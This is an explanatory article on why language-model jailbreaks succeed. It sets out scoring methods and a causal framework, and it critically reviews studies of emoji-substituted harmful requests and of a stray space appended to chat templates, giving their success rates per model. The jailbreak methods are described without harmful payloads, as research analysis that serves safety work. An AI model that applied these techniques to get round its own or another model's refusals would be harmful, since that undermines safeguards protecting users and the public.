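# Why Jailbreaks Work: Training-Data and Architectural Explanations

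## What a jailbreak is, and what it means to blame data or architecture

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, what text comes next. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. It might wrap the request in a story, translate it into a rare language, or swap some words for symbols. Jailbreaking has become harder over the years, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, users can still sometimes get harmful output just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

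It is odd that this works, since the reworded request is for the same thing as the plain one. People have proposed four possible explanations. The first is the web text from which the model first learned language. For example, emojis can weaken refusals, perhaps because many of them appear online beside scams and pirated films. The second is the design of the network. The third is that safety training may not have covered some kinds of input. The fourth is chance, since two training runs on the same text do not produce the same model.

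All four explanations sound plausible, but blaming a jailbreak on training data means very little until someone says what would have happened with different data.

### How developers build a language model

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has a number, and the network works with a list of values it looks up for that number, not with the letters themselves. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give the example of "dogs". One tokenizer keeps the word whole, while another cuts it into "dog" and "s", so that the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to get the plural from the "s". Developers usually fit a tokenizer to a sample of text. A common method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols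 into a new token until the vocabulary is full, so frequent strings end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The network's architecture, or design, specifies which units connect and what they compute, while training determines the weights. Most leading models are transformers. Their distinctive part is attention, which identifies the earlier tokens that matter most for each token and draws information from them. A state-space model instead carries the context along in a running state, without looking back at earlier tokens.

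The next step is pretraining, in which the network processes a corpus of mostly web text and, at every token, assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a few trillion tokens, the network has learned grammar, chemistry, Python and the style of scam emails. Given a harmful request, a model that has only been pretrained continues the text in a way that the corpus makes likely, which may well mean answering rather than refusing.

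Post-training turns the result into an assistant. The open model Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, then a short stage on long documents. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference tuning then adjusts the weights to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass some check. For the version with 32 billion weights, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

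Pretraining and post-training differ far more in amount of text than in days. For the smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. Only some of those 45 billion tokens relate to safety. The stages also overlap somewhat, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data into midtraining.

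Refusal comes mostly from post-training. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and when comparing answers, they favour the one that refuses. This trains the model to write certain text after certain text. It generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, by predicting the next token, and the network contains no separate safety mechanism for a jailbreak to disable. Companies often do put separate filters around a model, but the explanations discussed here concern the model itself. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

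### How researchers score a jailbreak

In *Jailbroken*, an early and influential paper, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) judged whether a jailbreak had worked by sorting the model's answers into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases. They chose not to grade the on-topic responses for quality or accuracy, because they wanted to know how to get past the refusal. That is a fair choice for their question, but it leaves open whether the answers would help anybody do harm.

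The non-refusal rate is the share of sampled answers that are not refusals, whether or not they contain anything harmful. The attack success rate is instead the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak obtains an answer that a stated judge counts as harmful. A judge can be a person or a program. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They distinguish this function from the real criterion of harm, which it often approximates poorly.

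The crudest judge searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, explains why this fails, and why detectors of toxic language fail too: a rude answer can be useless, and a dangerous one can be perfectly polite. A better known alternative is the StrongREJECT rubric of Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

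score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero. So does waffle with the lowest rating on both counts. An answer with ratings of 3 and 4 gets (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63.

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend more on how the answers are judged than on which jailbreak is used. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three open models. Phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. The team read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

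This is an extreme case, but the bias is general. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and phrase matching overshot the human ratings by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.012 for their own rubric. They found that part of the reason is that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model worse at the task. Mu tested a more elaborate judge, from the widely used test suite JailbreakBench, on a set of answers that contained no outright refusals, and found that human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported. Even spotting a refusal is hard to automate. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a standard classifier that put the average non-refusal rate of their models at 52.8%, but an audit of its labels lowered the figure to 27.8%.

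The number of tries also matters. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, 90 tries produce at least one success about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues put each of the 50 requests to an older model, Llama 2, 100 times with no jailbreak. Phrase matching flagged at least one "success" for every request, and the stricter judge flagged at least one for half of them. Two attack success rates are therefore worth comparing only if the judge and the number of tries match, including when the comparison is between a model before and after a change to its training.

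### Each explanation is a claim about a change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a long-standing view that A causes B if a suitable manipulation of A would change B. The standard example of a correlation that fails this test is a barometer. Its needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, because air pressure drives both. A fact about the corpus could likewise correlate with a jailbreak's success without causing it. For example, an emoji that often appears near scams may also be rare, or absent from the safety training, and either of those could weaken the refusal instead.

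With that in mind, the four explanations come out as follows.

- A data cause: pretrain the same architecture on a different corpus, apply the same post-training, and the weakness goes away.
- An architectural cause: pretrain a different network design on the same corpus, apply the same post-training, and the weakness goes away.
- A post-training cause: take the same pretrained model, give it different safety training, and the weakness goes away.
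- Run-to-run chance: repeat the pretraining with the same corpus and design, apply the same post-training, and the weakness goes away.

These definitions are too easy to satisfy unless a claim names the change to the corpus or network, and the changed model remains about as capable as the original. A corpus with no emojis would surely change how a model handles emojis, and a network too weak to read a coded request would never answer one. For the emoji case, the named change might be to remove contamination (harmful or misleading text in the contexts where the emoji appears) while leaving the emoji itself and the rest of the corpus alone.

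The definitions also don't exclude each other. Developers can often patch a particular jailbreak by adding examples of it to the safety training, which, by the letter of the definition, shows a post-training cause. But the patch can work even if the corpus created the weakness it covers up. Two explanations conflict only where they predict different results for the same experiment.

Each new corpus requires a new pretraining run, so any comparison of corpora also includes chance differences between runs, which can't be held fixed. The only remedy is to train several models on each corpus and compare their average results.

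### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers pretrain two network designs, A and B, each on an original corpus and on an edited one that lacks the suspect contexts. All models get the same tokenizer and post-training. The researchers then measure the attack success rate of one jailbreak, in percent, with one judge. Here are three possible outcomes.

| Pattern | A, original corpus | A, edited corpus | B, original corpus | B, edited corpus |
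|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 40 | 10 | 38 | 9 |
| Architecture | 40 | 38 | 10 | 9 |
| Both needed | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the top row, editing the corpus lowers the result by 30 points for design A and 29 for design B, while switching designs barely changes it. This points to data. The middle row points to architecture, because editing the corpus changes the result by only a point or two, while switching from A to B changes it by about 30 with either corpus.

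In the bottom row, the edit takes 30 points off design A and nothing off design B. The jailbreak works only on a model with design A and the original corpus, so changing either is enough to stop it. This means the weakness can't be divided into a share due to data and a share due to architecture. Editing the corpus removes 30 points and so does changing the design, which adds up to 60 points for a weakness that is only 30 points above the floor. The biologist Richard Lewontin described the same problem with genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 article). He pictures two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

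It also shows why one comparison is not enough. A team that tested only design B would conclude that the corpus plays no part. The opposite pattern is also possible, with rates of 40, 40, 40 and 10. Either cause is then sufficient alone, so the rate falls only when the team changes both.

Small differences in such a table can't be interpreted without repeated runs. Among the small models that Chang and colleagues studied, a single model's average non-refusal rate typically differed by about 3.4 points from the average for its corpus. Variation of that size could easily account for a gap between 40 and 38, but not one between 40 and 10.

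Experiments like this exist, but not yet for jailbreaks. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied the corpus, the tokenizer or the architecture while matching models on the other two. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model. The paper measured how a model's prediction error on ordinary web text relates to its error on test questions. Changing the corpus shifted that relation substantially, while changing the tokenizer or architecture barely affected it. This is decent evidence that quite different designs learn similar things from the same text, but it is not direct evidence about refusals, which the paper did not measure. There was also too little computing power to train every combination, so the experiments could have missed a pattern like the one in the bottom row.

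### Tokenizers and weights

Tokenizers are hard to classify as either data or architecture. An algorithm derives the vocabulary from text, which makes the tokenizer look like data, but developers freeze it before pretraining begins, and from then on it acts like part of the design. The text used to build it may also differ from the model's training text. According to *Beyond Text Compression* (2025), there is broad agreement that a tokenizer and its model should ideally learn from the same kind of text, yet some developers borrow an existing tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta reused the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 for its OPT models.

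Suppose an emoji was rare in the text used to fit the tokenizer, so it reaches the network as a string of fragments. If those fragments weaken the refusal, cleaning the pretraining corpus will not help as long as the old tokenizer stays in place. Fitting a new tokenizer to the cleaned corpus would change both the data and the tokenizer, so it is best to treat the tokenizer as a separate factor with its own experiments.

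Such experiments are feasible. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights, each with a different tokenizer. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenizers and found that the choice affected how well a model predicts text in each of 31 languages, by more than the variation between repeated runs. Neither team tested refusals. Their work also shows that researchers cannot hold "all else fixed", because tokenizers differ in how much text each token covers, so researchers can equalise the number of tokens or the amount of text, but not both. In the 14-model experiment, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with one tokenizer and 471 with another.

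The internal signal that a jailbreak suppresses depends on both architecture and training. The architecture determines which weights a model has, but training sets their values, so the corpus, the design and the post-training all shape the signal. Finding the signal is therefore not enough to blame the architecture, even though the signal is part of the network. The finding shows how the refusal fails, but learning whether a different corpus or design would have prevented the failure requires testing a changed model.

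### What a model knows, how often it breaks, and on which prompts

The word "weakness" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to what the model knows as well as how easily its refusals are bypassed. Souly and colleagues stress that StrongREJECT scores depend on both willingness and capability, and a change to the corpus can affect either. If the corpus loses every page about picking locks, the model will give fewer useful answers about locks, and the attack success rate on those requests will fall. Its refusals may still be just as easy to bypass, which the non-refusal rate would show. Anyone who wants to show that the corpus weakens refusal therefore has to rule out a change in capability.

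Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts. If each failed on 50 out of 100 jailbreaks and they had none of the 50 in common, a list of attacks that work on one would be useless against the other. Chang and colleagues therefore record a vulnerability profile for each model, which is its non-refusal rate on each prompt in a fixed set of jailbreaks. They compared 150 models from 25 data recipes, meaning corpora that differ in their sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing.

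The data recipe accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance between models in how often they broke, with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). Lewontin's warning applies to this figure, which describes the spread among these particular models and would change with a different selection of recipes. The profiles, however, were almost as similar between models with different recipes (a correlation of 0.779, where 1 is perfect agreement) as between models with the same recipe but separate pretraining runs (0.811). So a model's data could largely explain how often it breaks without explaining much about why one run breaks on a prompt that another refuses.

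## The emoji study and its training-data hypothesis

In *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore suggest that emojis weaken refusals because of where they appear online. They showed that harmful requests written partly in emojis got past the safety training of seven well-known models, then searched a web corpus for a possible reason. They posted the paper in September 2025 and published it in March 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

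The paper's main test of the jailbreak covers more than 10,000 answers, but its search for a cause in the training data covers only 398 entries from one corpus.

### Seven models and 520 rewritten requests

The team started from AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests on 32 topics such as hacking and murder. They had a language model rewrite each request with emojis, some replacing incriminating words and others placed in front of the request to make it look like a game or a puzzle. People then read the results and corrected any whose meaning had changed.

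Cui and colleagues sent the rewritten requests to seven models and ran every experiment three times to allow for chance. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Their main measure, the harmfulness ratio, is the percentage of answers that scored 5, so it is an attack success rate with a strict threshold.

The judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. Cui and colleagues mention earlier work in which emojis caused judge models to miss harmful content. If that happened here, the ratios are too low. The differences between versions of a request are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

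To find out what the emojis contribute, the team made two further versions of the rewritten requests, one with the emojis turned back into words and one with the emojis deleted. The table gives the harmfulness ratio for each version, in percent.

| Model | Original request | Emojis deleted | Emojis turned into words | With emojis | Share of the rise due to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 13.00 | 14.00 | 65.76 | 21% |
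| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 15.48 | 16.32 | 47.50 | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.69 | 21.90 | 55.19 | 65.19 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.00 | 24.62 | 42.76 | 64.04 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 7.12 | 2.34 | 28.46 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 16.33 − 0.20 = 16.13 | 16.33 | 40.19 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.00 | 32.51 | 30.25 | 39.81 | 76% |

The last column shows how much of the total rise, from the original request to the version with emojis, comes from rewording alone. For GPT-4o, rewording raises the ratio from 0 to 14%, and adding emojis raises it to 66%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewording raises it from 8% to 55%, and emojis add only 10 points. Averaged over the seven models, rewording produces about half of the rise. An explanation based on the history of emojis can only account for the other half, and for very little of the rise for Gemini 1.5 Pro or the larger Qwen model.

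Even these shares may slightly overstate the jailbreak's effect. The team began the prompts with an instruction to answer directly and briefly, because models otherwise tended to explain the emojis at length. If the original requests lacked this instruction, it caused some of the rise.

Deleting the emojis leaves sentences without their incriminating words, yet between 7% and 33% of the answers still get the top score for harm. Either the rest of the sentence reveals the subject, or the judge scores harm too high. For Qwen 2.5 7B, deleting the emojis and replacing them with words give almost the same ratio (16.13% and 16.33%), and for the 72B model deletion gives a slightly higher one.

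On 50 especially harmful requests, Cui and colleagues also tested the two kinds of emoji separately. When they put the incriminating words back but left the playful emojis in front, the ratio fell by 18 points on average, and for Llama 3 it fell from 28% to zero. Removing only the playful emojis lowered the ratio by about 4 points on average and didn't change it for Llama 3 or the larger Qwen model. So the emojis that replace words account for most of the effect.

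The same 50 requests also worked in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, with success ratios from 16% (Qwen 2.5 7B in Spanish) to 76% (GPT-4o in French). There are no emoji-free versions in these languages, so how much the emojis contributed is unknown. The team also added emojis to prompts from three existing jailbreak methods, and the ratio rose in all 21 combinations of model and method, by between 2 points (one request out of 50) and 30 points.

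### Old models and few replications

All seven models are old by the standards of December 2026. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the GPT-4o version from August 2024. Google announced the newest, Gemini 2.0, in December 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2026.

The closest thing to an independent replication is a small study by Gopinadh and Hussain (2026), *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 emoji prompts and tested them on four open models from 2023 and 2024. The prompts obtained restricted content 10% of the time from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, 6% from Llama 3 8B, and never from Qwen 2 7B. Cui and colleagues found a rate of 28% for Llama 3 8B, but they used different prompts and scoring. Gopinadh and Hussain scored responses with keyword lists followed by a manual check. They didn't test plain-text versions of their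 prompts, so their results don't show whether the emojis helped.

The statistics in this smaller study are also questionable. Gopinadh and Hussain report a highly significant difference between the models, with a chi-square statistic of 32.94, but their published counts give a value of about 9.4, which chance could easily produce. A second paper, *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, 2026), reports the same success rates for the same four models, so it adds no new evidence.

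Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested emoji prompts while developing a new safety-training method in *LASA*, a more informative follow-up from the Tsinghua group. Before any extra training, the attack success rate was 29% for emojis that closely matched the words they replaced, and 33% for emojis whose meaning took several steps to work out. The best training method reduced these rates to 3% and 4%. The safety data was text in English, Chinese and Korean, with no special set of emoji prompts, and the pretraining was unchanged.

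A modest amount of fairly ordinary safety training was enough to override most of whatever models learn about emojis from web text. This limits how strong the weakness can be but, as with any patch, doesn't rule out the training corpus as a cause.

### What happens inside the models

Before turning to the corpus, Cui and colleagues tested whether emojis get past refusals because models don't understand them. They replaced the sensitive words in 100 harmful requests with related emojis and asked four models whether the emojis conveyed harmful intent. The answer was yes for 87% of the requests with GPT-4o, 81% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 65% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 41% with Llama 3 8B.

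There was no matching set of harmless emoji prompts, so some of these answers could come from a tendency to call any emoji prompt harmful. Still, the four models fall in the same order here as in the main test. GPT-4o recognised the harm most often and also gave the most harmful answers, while Llama 3 came last on both. Four models are too few to prove a link, but one is plausible because a model can't give a useful answer to a request it can't decode.

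The next measurement concerned the start of the answer. A refusal usually opens with a predictable token, such as the beginning of an apology. For each of 100 pairs of prompts, the team computed

change = log P(refusal token, given the emoji prompt) − log P(refusal token, given the original prompt)

A negative value means the emojis made the refusal less likely. If the probability dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, the change would be log(0.3) − log(0.9), or about −1.1. The values were consistently negative for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This result confirms the behaviour at a finer scale but doesn't explain it, since any successful jailbreak must make a refusal less likely. The measure is also closer to a non-refusal rate than to an attack success rate. In one published example, Llama 3 opens with a compliant phrase and then supplies no real content.

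The team also plotted the last-layer activations of Llama 3 and Qwen in two dimensions, using the last token of each prompt. The emoji prompts and the original prompts formed separate groups. They suggest that the emojis push a request outside the region where the model has learned to refuse. This may be true, but the plot is weak evidence for it. Yang and colleagues later found that requests in several languages group by meaning in a model's middle layers and by language in its late layers. Any change in how a request is written would therefore probably produce a gap in the last layer, whether or not it affects safety.

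Lastly, Cui and colleagues ran 1,393 emojis through the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which split over 97% of them into several tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer, for instance, splits the microbe emoji into three unreadable tokens and the word "microbe" into "micro" and "be". The emoji and the word share no tokens, so the emoji offers what the team calls an alternative channel for the same meaning.

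Fragmentation alone can't fully explain why the emoji prompts work. Many ordinary words also reach the network in pieces, and models learn what the combinations mean. The 87% recognition rate for GPT-4o suggests that they do the same for emojis. The tokenizer result does show that a refusal tied closely to particular word tokens would not be triggered when those tokens are missing.

### The search through the corpus

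None of this shows where the weakness came from. To explain it, Cui and colleagues turned to pretraining data, citing work by Lin and colleagues on how adding a single space can undo a refusal.

1. They listed the emojis that occurred more than 20 times in their 520 rewritten requests, which gave 61.
2. They took about 100,000 samples from C4, a public corpus of web text, and kept those that contained any of the 61 emojis. This left 398 entries.
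3. They read through the entries and noticed themes such as gambling, illegal downloads, fraud and pornography.
4. They had GPT-4o label each entry as toxic or not, and worked out what share of each emoji's entries was toxic.

They report that 20 of the 61 emojis (32.8%) appear in toxic contexts, and they list those for which more than 10% of the entries are toxic. For some emojis the share is above 30%, and the highest band in their table starts at 50%.

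The "toxic" text in the examples is mostly spam. One emoji that stands for money appears in text about trading cryptocurrency and in advice on making money through Instagram. Another, used throughout the harmful requests, accompanies adverts for Viagra, cash prizes and cheating tools for games. Some of this text may be illegal, but it is very different from instructions for hacking or murder.

Cui and colleagues claim only a "potential correlation" and say that the contexts "may increase the tolerance" for toxic output. They also allow that emojis may work because of "similar deficiencies in safety training" to those behind jailbreaks in rare languages. They close by recommending safety training that goes beyond literal language, rather than a cleaner corpus.

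### Is 20 out of 61 a lot?

The 398 entries average about 6.5 for each of the 61 emojis, or somewhat more if some entries contain several of the emojis. If an emoji has six or seven entries, a single toxic one puts it at around 15%, well above the 10% threshold. If it has only two, a single toxic entry puts it at 50%.

So the important question is how many emojis would pass by chance. Cui and colleagues give no figure for ordinary words, or for emojis that they didn't use, but another study offers a rough idea. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of the contents of several large corpora, used a classifier that marked a document as toxic if any sentence in it was toxic. It flagged 5.75% of C4. If each of an emoji's 6.5 entries had that chance of being toxic, the probability of at least one would be

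1 − (1 − 0.0575)^6.5 ≈ 0.32

That is 32% of the emojis, or between 19 and 20 out of 61. The probe found 20.

The match is partly luck. The classifier flagged toxic language, while GPT-4o flagged content such as fraud and gambling, and the share flagged depends heavily on the definition. When the same analysis used a list of toxic terms instead of the classifier, it flagged only 0.01% of C4. The calculation also assumes that every emoji has the same number of entries, and an uneven spread would lower the expected figure. The emojis with the highest shares are harder to explain by chance, unless they had very few entries. Even so, the headline figure of 32.8% is about what one might see if these emojis were no more contaminated than the average web page.

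A proper comparison is not difficult. *BeanCounter* (2024), which introduces a corpus of business text, compared the toxicity of sentences in that corpus containing words for demographic groups with that of a C4 sample containing the same words in the same proportions. Average toxicity was 59% to 89% lower in the business text. For emojis, one could apply GPT-4o's labelling to ordinary words of similar frequency and to emojis that never appeared in the jailbreak.

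That last group matters because a language model picked the 61 emojis to express harmful requests, many of which concern money, fraud or hacking. An emoji that means money will naturally turn up both in a request about fraud and in spam about getting rich. The emoji's meaning would then explain why it appears in both, and the spam need not have any effect on refusals.

Cui and colleagues also did not test whether emojis with a larger share of toxic entries make better jailbreaks. They could have compared each emoji's share with the success of the prompts that contain it, since they had already scored the prompts and 61 emojis each occurred in them more than 20 times. Without that comparison, the "potential correlation" has no measured strength. It rests on two general observations, that emojis weaken refusals and that some emojis appear in toxic entries.

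### C4 as a stand-in

The companies behind the seven models have mostly not disclosed their pretraining corpora, so the team used C4, which comes from an April 2019 web crawl, as a substitute. A pattern in C4 could well appear in other web corpora, but its heavy filtering makes it an unusual place to look for emojis.

One filter removed any page from C4 that contained a banned word. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. Many of the removed pages were presumably pornographic, so C4 probably understates how often emojis appear beside pornography.

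Another filter dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. People often end a line with an emoji instead of a full stop, so the filter would have removed all of those lines, whether friendly or spam. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a newer web corpus that doesn't use this rule, reports that the rule alone removes around 30% of the text. The two filters could bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The share of toxic contexts in GPT-4o's training data, for example, could be much higher or lower than in C4.

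The sample also provides little or no evidence about individual models. Emojis added 52 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and contamination might explain that gap if GPT-4o's training corpus was more contaminated. But the study uses one corpus to represent all seven models, so it can't test this.

### Rare, but strongly associated?

Cui and colleagues infer that emojis are rare in the pretraining corpus because of the way tokenizers split them. They also infer from the C4 probe that emojis have acquired strong associations from that corpus. These claims are in tension, since it is unclear how a model could learn so much about something that rarely appears in its training data.

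A string can make up a small share of the text and still occur often enough for a model to learn plenty from it. Only about 0.4% of the entries in the sample contained any of the 61 emojis. If the same share held for all 365 million documents in C4, nearly 1.5 million documents would contain at least one, or about 24,000 per emoji.

Both claims can therefore be true, but as explanations they imply different things about which emojis should work best. If emojis work because they are rare, the least familiar ones should be the most effective, as long as the model can still understand them, whereas if they work because of toxic associations, the most effective ones should be those that often appeared in toxic text in the training data.

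### Why would toxic contexts weaken a refusal?

The most serious difficulty with the hypothesis is explaining why toxic contexts in the training data would make emojis less likely to trigger a refusal when they seem to have the opposite effect on words. Plain words for fraud, drugs and weapons also appear in toxic contexts, surely more often than most emojis do, yet they make a model more likely to refuse. GPT-4o gave no top-scoring answer to any of the 520 original requests, which are full of such words.

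Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a single harmful word, unrelated to the request, to the end of prompts that eight open models had answered. Refusals rose in all eight, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The researchers then measured how strongly each of 71,583 words pushes one model, Qwen3.5-4B, towards refusing. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime had the strongest effect.

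Zhang and colleagues didn't test emojis or examine the contexts of words in a pretraining corpus, and they note that they haven't shown where the reaction comes from. But the words they found most strongly associated with refusal are ones anyone would expect to find in toxic text. On this evidence, a toxic association should make an emoji less effective as a jailbreak.

One possible defense of the data explanation is that the label "toxic" covers text from very different contexts. The word "fraud" appears in news reports, court records and warnings from banks, most of which condemn it. Scammers rarely use the word but do use emojis, usually followed by more of the sales pitch. A model that has learned to continue such text might then be more likely to comply with a request containing emojis. This would explain why emojis increase compliance rather than reduce it, and one could check it by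 sorting the entries into those that promote something harmful and those that warn against it. Cui and colleagues didn't do this, so for now the explanation is plausible but untested.

Another reply is that the model learns what emojis mean, including their illicit meanings, from web text during pretraining, while safety training mainly teaches it to refuse requests written in ordinary words. It then understands a harmful request written with emojis but doesn't refuse it. Cui and colleagues hint at this, writing that the polluted data "may facilitate the malicious intent understanding". It also fits the finding that the models that recognised the harm most often were the easiest to jailbreak.

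This account is probably better than the one about tolerance, but it makes contamination much less important. The model learns what emojis mean from the corpus, but the jailbreak works because of a gap in safety training. A model could also learn from honest text that an emoji stands for money. Removing the scams from the corpus might then leave the jailbreak intact, or weaken it only by making the model worse at reading emojis.

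A third possibility is that the relevant associations are playful, not harmful. Cui and colleagues describe one emoji that often opens their rewritten requests and that appears in C4 mostly beside descriptions of games. They suggest that it leads the model to treat a harmful request as a task within a game. This would explain why the emoji increases compliance, since there is good reason for a model to go along with a game. The ranking of words by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Words that name a playful or literary style are at the opposite end of the ranking from slurs and violent crime, and adding one of these style words to a harmful prompt lowered refusals by about 19 points on average.

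This would be an effect of training data, but not of contamination, since nobody would remove descriptions of games from a corpus to make a model safer. It also explains only a small part of the jailbreak's effect. Removing the playful emojis lowered the ratio by about 4 points on average, while restoring the incriminating words lowered it by 18. The playful emojis may have a larger effect when those words are present. GPT-4o's ratio was 40% with the words restored and the playful emojis kept, compared with 14% when all the emojis were replaced with words. But the two figures come from different sets of requests, and for Llama 3 and the larger Qwen model, the ratio was higher when all the emojis were replaced.

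The simplest explanation is that replacing a word with an emoji removes whatever in the word prompted the refusal, so the emoji needs no special associations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in a harmful prompt with a milder synonym rather than an emoji, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points across the eight models.

The emoji study itself contains evidence for this. In six of the seven models, the average harm score was higher when the team deleted the emojis than when they turned them back into words, although the difference was negligible for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama 3, for example, averaged 2.16 out of 5 after deletion and 1.22 with the words. Removing the alarming words made the answers more harmful even when nothing replaced them. The emojis raised the scores further, most likely because the model could infer the missing words from them.

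On this account, an emoji's toxic associations hinder the attacker, so the emojis with the least toxic associations should make the best jailbreaks. If Cui and colleagues are right about tolerance, the emojis with the most toxic associations should work best instead.

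## How the usual context of a token can displace a refusal

Cui and colleagues took from *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) the idea that a symbol's usual context can undo a refusal. The earlier paper supports it better. Lin, Brown and colleagues found that one stray space could stop several chatbots from refusing, and they traced the effect to what normally follows a lone space in web text. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the study is now mainly useful as a worked example.

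### A stray space

Before a user's request reaches a chatbot, a program inserts it into a chat template, a fixed text that labels who is speaking and often includes instructions for the model. The template ends where the assistant's turn begins, and the model writes its answer from there. During another experiment, Lin and colleagues accidentally left a space after the end of the template, and an open model called Vicuna began to answer harmful requests.

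They then tested the space on 11 open models, using 100 requests from AdvBench. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the figures below are non-refusal rates, in percent. They also read 80 of the answers themselves and agreed with this label for 74.

| Model | Normal template | Space added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1 | 72 |
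| Guanaco 7B | 36 | 100 |
| Guanaco 13B | 12 | 93 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 58 |
| Falcon 7B | 73 | 84 |
| MPT 7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 |

The effect depends on where the space is. At the start of the template, or on either side of the user's request, it left the smaller Vicuna model at 3%. People who use a chatbot through a website can't normally type anything after the end of the template, so Lin and colleagues present the space as a probe rather than a practical attack. A developer could still add one by mistake. In the version published at AAAI, Lin and colleagues add that Claude and GPT-3.5 behaved the same way.

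### From a lone space to a numbered list

Almost every English word follows a space, so tokenizers usually merge the space with the word, and " dog" with its leading space becomes a single token. A space gets its own token only in the few settings where no merge applies.

To find those settings, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of C4 through the models' tokenizers and recorded the tokens on either side of each lone space. With every tokenizer, the most common type of token after the space was a number. One reason is that some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, split numbers into single digits and don't merge a digit with the space before it.

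This suggests an explanation for the lost refusals. When a lone space appears where the answer should begin, the model predicts a number, and a number at the start of an answer usually opens a list. Lists are common in helpful answers. Lin and colleagues found a numbered list in about 27% of 365,184 chatbot answers from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, after refusals had been removed. Once the model has started a list, the answer can no longer begin with the usual words of a refusal, and the first few tokens largely determine the rest of the answer.

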